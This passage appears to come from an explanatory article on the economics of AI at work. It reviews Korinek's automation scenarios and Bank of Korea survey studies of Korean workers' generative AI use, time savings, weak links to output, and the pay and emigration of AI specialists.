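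Korinek wrote the closest successor, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), with different co-authors, including Jones. Published by the Anthropic Institute, it covers only the years to 2030 and only the automation of cognitive work. Unlike the 2024 model, it allows for unemployment, because displaced office workers have to search for new jobs. In its extreme scenario, which Korinek and his colleagues compare with Korinek and Suh's, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 percent higher.

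Those other wages rise because the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work stays scarce. Automated research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

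## What AI has changed at work in Korea so far

Korinek and Suh's scenarios depend on assumptions about how fast machines take over tasks. In the three Issue Notes he has co-written for the Bank of Korea, Suh studies how people already use AI and how much those with AI skills earn.

### Half of workers have used AI at work

In May and June 2025, the bank's research department surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 online. It set quotas by occupation, age and sex and weighted the answers to match the working population. Kim and colleagues published the first results that August. In the survey, 63.5 percent of workers had used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code), and 51.8 percent had used it for work. By comparison, the internet had reached 7.8 percent three years after its commercial launch.

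Much of this use was still experimental. According to The Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*, 17.1 percent of workers used AI regularly for work. Among workers under 30, 67.5 percent had used it at work, compared with 35.6 percent of those aged 50 to 64. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and occupation, and weighting does not correct for that.

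The article also compares the results with figures for the United States:

| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 51.8% | 26.5% |
| Hours of use per week | 5 to 7 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Working time saved | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Potential productivity gain | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In a 40-hour week, 3.8 percent is about an hour and a half. If the survey figures are taken literally, Korean users save 13 to 18 minutes for each hour they spend with AI, while Americans save about an hour or more. The gap is so large that the surveys probably measured hours of use differently. The reported hours of use in Korea also look high, since only a third of those who use AI at work there do so regularly. Perhaps many respondents described a day on which they used AI rather than a typical day.

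Time savings varied widely between workers. The Asia Business Daily reports that 54.1 percent saved no time. If this is a share of AI users, as seems likely, the rest saved about 8 percent of their working time on average, or more than three hours a week.

In the same survey, about 11 percent of workers said they already worked alongside autonomous robots, a share that Kim and colleagues expect to reach 27 percent. Nearly half of workers (48.6 percent) thought AI would be good for society, and 17.5 percent thought it would be bad. About a third were willing to pay into a fund for AI development, which the economists estimate could raise 38 trillion won over five years. That estimate is generous, because respondents did not have to pay anything when they said yes.

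### From 3.8 percent of working time to 1.0 percent of output

The potential productivity gain is the extra output that would follow if workers used all the time they saved to produce more. It is much smaller than 3.8 percent, partly because that figure covers only people who use AI. Averaged over all workers, the saving is about

0.518 × 3.8 = 2.0 percent of working time.

Output also grows more slowly than labor if capital stays the same. A bakery whose staff work 2 percent more hours with the same ovens will usually bake less than 2 percent more bread. Suh and colleagues write in the June 2026 note that they based their estimate on a production function, which allows for this. If each extra percent of labor adds about half a percent to output, the 2.0 percent becomes about 1.0 percent. This simplified calculation accounts for most of the difference.

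They call 1.0 percent an upper bound, because workers may spend some of the saved time resting. South Korea's output grew by 3.9 percent between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, so on this estimate AI could account for at most a quarter of that growth. (Central Banking gives 3.9 percent as the working time saved, but the figure in the note is 3.8 percent.) The estimate counts only saved time, so it leaves out gains in quality, such as when AI helps someone write a better report in the same number of hours.

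### New staff and heavy users save the most

The June note compares groups of AI users in the same 2025 survey, holding characteristics such as age, education, occupation and income constant. The half who used AI most saved 3.3 percentage points more of their working time than the other half. Suh and colleagues suggest that practice makes people better at using AI. But people could also be using AI more because their work suits it, in which case getting the others to use it more might not save them as much time.

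Workers with above-average time at their current employer saved 1.3 points less than newer staff. The economists conclude that AI makes up for a lack of experience and so narrows gaps in skill. This fits Suh's theory, in which an AI manager helps the least skilled most. But a senior engineer who changed jobs last year counts as inexperienced by this measure. Other measures of skill show the opposite pattern. University graduates saved 1.0 point more than people who finished only high school. Professionals saved 1.4 points more than office workers, and people in elementary jobs, such as cleaners, saved 2.3 points less. So AI may help new staff catch up with colleagues while giving workers in well-paid occupations a further advantage.

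### Saved time did not go with more output

The realized productivity gain is the extra output that workers actually produce. To measure it, Suh and colleagues used survey respondents' reports of how AI had changed the amount of work they got through in each of their tasks. They averaged each worker's answers and found a correlation of 0.00 between that average and the time the worker had saved.

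They then ran a regression on 1,801 workers that controlled for personal characteristics. For each extra 1 percent of time saved, the amount of work done rose by 0.011 percent, with a standard error of 0.166. If people had used all the saved time for more of the same work, the increase would have been about 1 percent, but the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is only about a third of a percent. Taken at face value, the answers are hard to reconcile with a strong average link between saved time and output.

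For each 1 percent of time saved, the self-employed increased their work by 1.0 point more than employees did. Professionals increased theirs by 0.7 points more than office workers, people under 40 by 0.6 points more than those aged 50 to 64, and heavy users by 0.5 points more than light users.

These are differences between groups, so a positive number alone does not mean that a group turned much of its saved time into work. The reference worker in this regression, whose figure is −0.78, is a woman over 50 with a high school education who does office work in manufacturing and uses AI lightly. Her figure would be about 0.27 if she were self-employed, and about 0.96 if she were instead a professional in her thirties who used AI heavily, which would mean turning almost all of her saved time into work.

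The −0.78 is imprecise, so these sums are not very reliable. Suh and colleagues also tested 32 such differences. If none of the differences were real, about three would still be significant at the 10 percent level by chance, and seven were. Some of the pattern is probably real, but the evidence for any one group is weaker than it looks.

### How far to trust self-reports

Few people know exactly how long their work would have taken without AI, or how much more work they now do. Suh and colleagues warn about the resulting errors in the output measure. Random errors in reported time savings matter too, because they push the estimated link between time savings and output toward zero. If half of the variation in reported savings were noise, a true link of 0.6 would show up as 0.3.

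A bigger problem is that people can benefit from AI either by finishing sooner or by producing more. Suppose it lets two analysts write reports twice as fast. One writes ten reports, as before, and finishes in half the time. The other keeps working full time and writes twenty. Depending on how they understand the questions, the first may report only a large time saving and the second only extra work. Saved time and extra output would then be negatively correlated, even though both analysts are twice as productive per hour. So average output could rise considerably even if the correlation is zero.

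Official statistics avoid these problems, and Suh and colleagues use them to compare industries. The correlation between an industry's AI use and its productivity growth, relative to its pre-pandemic trend, was 0.11 from late 2019 to late 2025 and −0.10 when measured from late 2022. The comparison follows the approach of *Mind the Gap* (2026), in which Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that productivity in the United States has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI. The Korean chart has only 16 industries, too few to distinguish a moderate link from none. Even so, the American result is a good reason not to assume that the near-zero correlations in Korea hold elsewhere.

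### Where the saved time may go

Suh and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing output. Most people use AI for single tasks without changing the rest of their routine, and AI cut working time by more than 20 percent in only 4.4 percent of tasks. For example, an analyst may finish a report in half the time but wait as long as before for a manager's approval. In the AGI paper, slow tasks likewise limit the gains from speeding up others.

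AI use is also less common among companies than among workers. In a 2024 business survey, only 9.6 percent of firms used AI, while 51.8 percent of workers did a year later. Many workers have apparently taken up AI on their own, but they can't redesign a department by themselves.

Pay may also matter, because an employee on a fixed salary gains little by asking for more work. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) with professional illustrators. AI raised the quality of their work per hour but reduced the benefit of further effort. Many stopped earlier, and some handed in worse pictures than they would have made without AI.

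The results for the self-employed fit this explanation, but they fit the one about routines equally well. A freelance translator keeps the income from extra work and can also reorganize the working day without asking anyone, so the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters to employers because paying bonuses wouldn't shorten the wait for approvals.

The economists mainly propose redesigning work by type of task. In standardized tasks, such as bookkeeping or checking documents against rules, it is clear what counts as a good result. They would let AI do most of this work, while people set goals, check results and handle exceptions. In open tasks, such as research or business strategy, they would use AI for drafts and ideas and leave the decisions to people. Companies would also have to plan what staff do with the time they save, for example by serving more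 customers.

Suh and colleagues see a risk in their own proposal. New employees have traditionally learned their work through standardized tasks, so a company that gives these tasks to AI may later lack people who can do the open ones. They suggest that beginners join open tasks early, first watching, then assisting and finally leading, and that senior staff spend some of the time they save teaching them. This seems sensible, but the survey did not test this or any other redesign of work.

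### Could the gains still come?

Suh and colleagues think the missing productivity gains from AI may only be delayed. They compare AI with computers, which spread through American offices for years before productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Economists call it a J-curve when firms first spend time and money on training and reorganization for a new technology and see the gains later. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, gives similar reasons why studies of particular jobs find productivity gains of 15 to 60 percent that have not yet appeared in national statistics.

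This kind of delay can be long. Nam, another Bank of Korea economist, found no statistically significant effect on firms' productivity up to five years after they adopted AI. Firms that adopted it expanded research spending and entered new lines of business faster at first, but these effects faded within two to three years. Any firm observed for five years must have adopted AI before ChatGPT was released, so the finding provides little evidence about generative AI itself. But it suggests that firms may not sustain the investments the J-curve depends on.

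The June 2026 note describes AI use a year earlier, and the bank has since collected new data. *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (Lee, 2026) reports on a Bank of Korea survey of 16,342 workers from August and September 2026. The share using AI for work had risen to 66.5 percent, and users saved 9.2 percent of their time, more than twice as much as in 2025. By the simplified calculation above, that would be a potential gain of about 3 percent. But saved time was still only weakly correlated with the amount or quality of work.

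In 2025, Samil Oh, Suh's team head, said that saving an hour and a half per week was too little to change how companies work, but that saving five or ten hours would be different. The new figure is about 3.7 hours. If the link to output is still weak once workers save five hours or more, delay will be a much less convincing explanation for the weak link.

### Pay and emigration among AI specialists

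The December 2025 note is about people who have AI skills, rather than those who use AI at work. Suh and colleagues used public LinkedIn profiles compiled by the company Revelio Labs, covering about 1.1 million people who worked in Korea at some point between 2010 and 2024. They classified people as AI workers if their profiles showed at least one skill from a list of core AI skills. By this definition, Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024. Of these, 58 percent had a master's degree or doctorate, and 64 percent had studied engineering.

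The definition is broad enough to include a programmer who lists machine learning after a short course, but it may miss a researcher with an outdated profile. Part of the rapid growth over the past decade may also come from people adding AI skills to their profiles because employers started looking for those skills.

A wage premium is the extra pay that people with a certain skill earn compared with similar people without it. The comparison has to be between similar people because AI workers have more degrees and longer careers, which would raise their pay anyway. Suh and colleagues put the Korean premium for AI skills at about 6 percent in 2024. The premium is about 25 percent in the United States, 18 percent in Canada and 15 percent in Britain, France and Australia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *They Might All Be Lost Abroad*. The article lists Park Geunyong as a fourth author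 of their note.

The salaries in the data are estimates, since LinkedIn profiles do not normally state pay. If the estimates depend mainly on job title and employer, they miss raises that a company gives an individual employee for AI skills. Employers' answers suggest a higher premium. Small and medium-sized companies said they already paid AI specialists 13.8 percent extra and would pay up to 18.2 percent, but they may have been comparing specialists with their average staff.

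About 11,000 AI workers, or 16 percent of the total, were abroad in 2024, compared with about 10 percent of other workers. (The 16 percent is correct only if the 57,000 are those still in Korea, for a total of 68,000.) More AI workers left than arrived in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). According to the note, AI workers are also 27 percentage points more likely than others to work abroad. This cannot refer to the same shares, since only 16 percent of AI workers are abroad. It may be a relative difference of 27 percent.

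Career profiles probably overstate emigration in one way and understate it in another. People who want to work abroad have more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile, which makes emigration look more common than it is. But the sample includes only people who have worked in Korea, so it misses a Korean who earns a doctorate in California and takes a first job there.

Oh names low pay as one of the main reasons specialists leave. That is plausible, but emigration can also lower the measured premium. If the best-paid specialists move to the United States, the average pay of those who remain is lower, so the Korean premium shrinks even if no employer cuts pay. About 69 percent of both large and mid-sized companies plan to hire more AI specialists, so Suh and colleagues expect the premium to keep rising. They recommend internationally competitive pay, better research conditions and clearer career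 paths.
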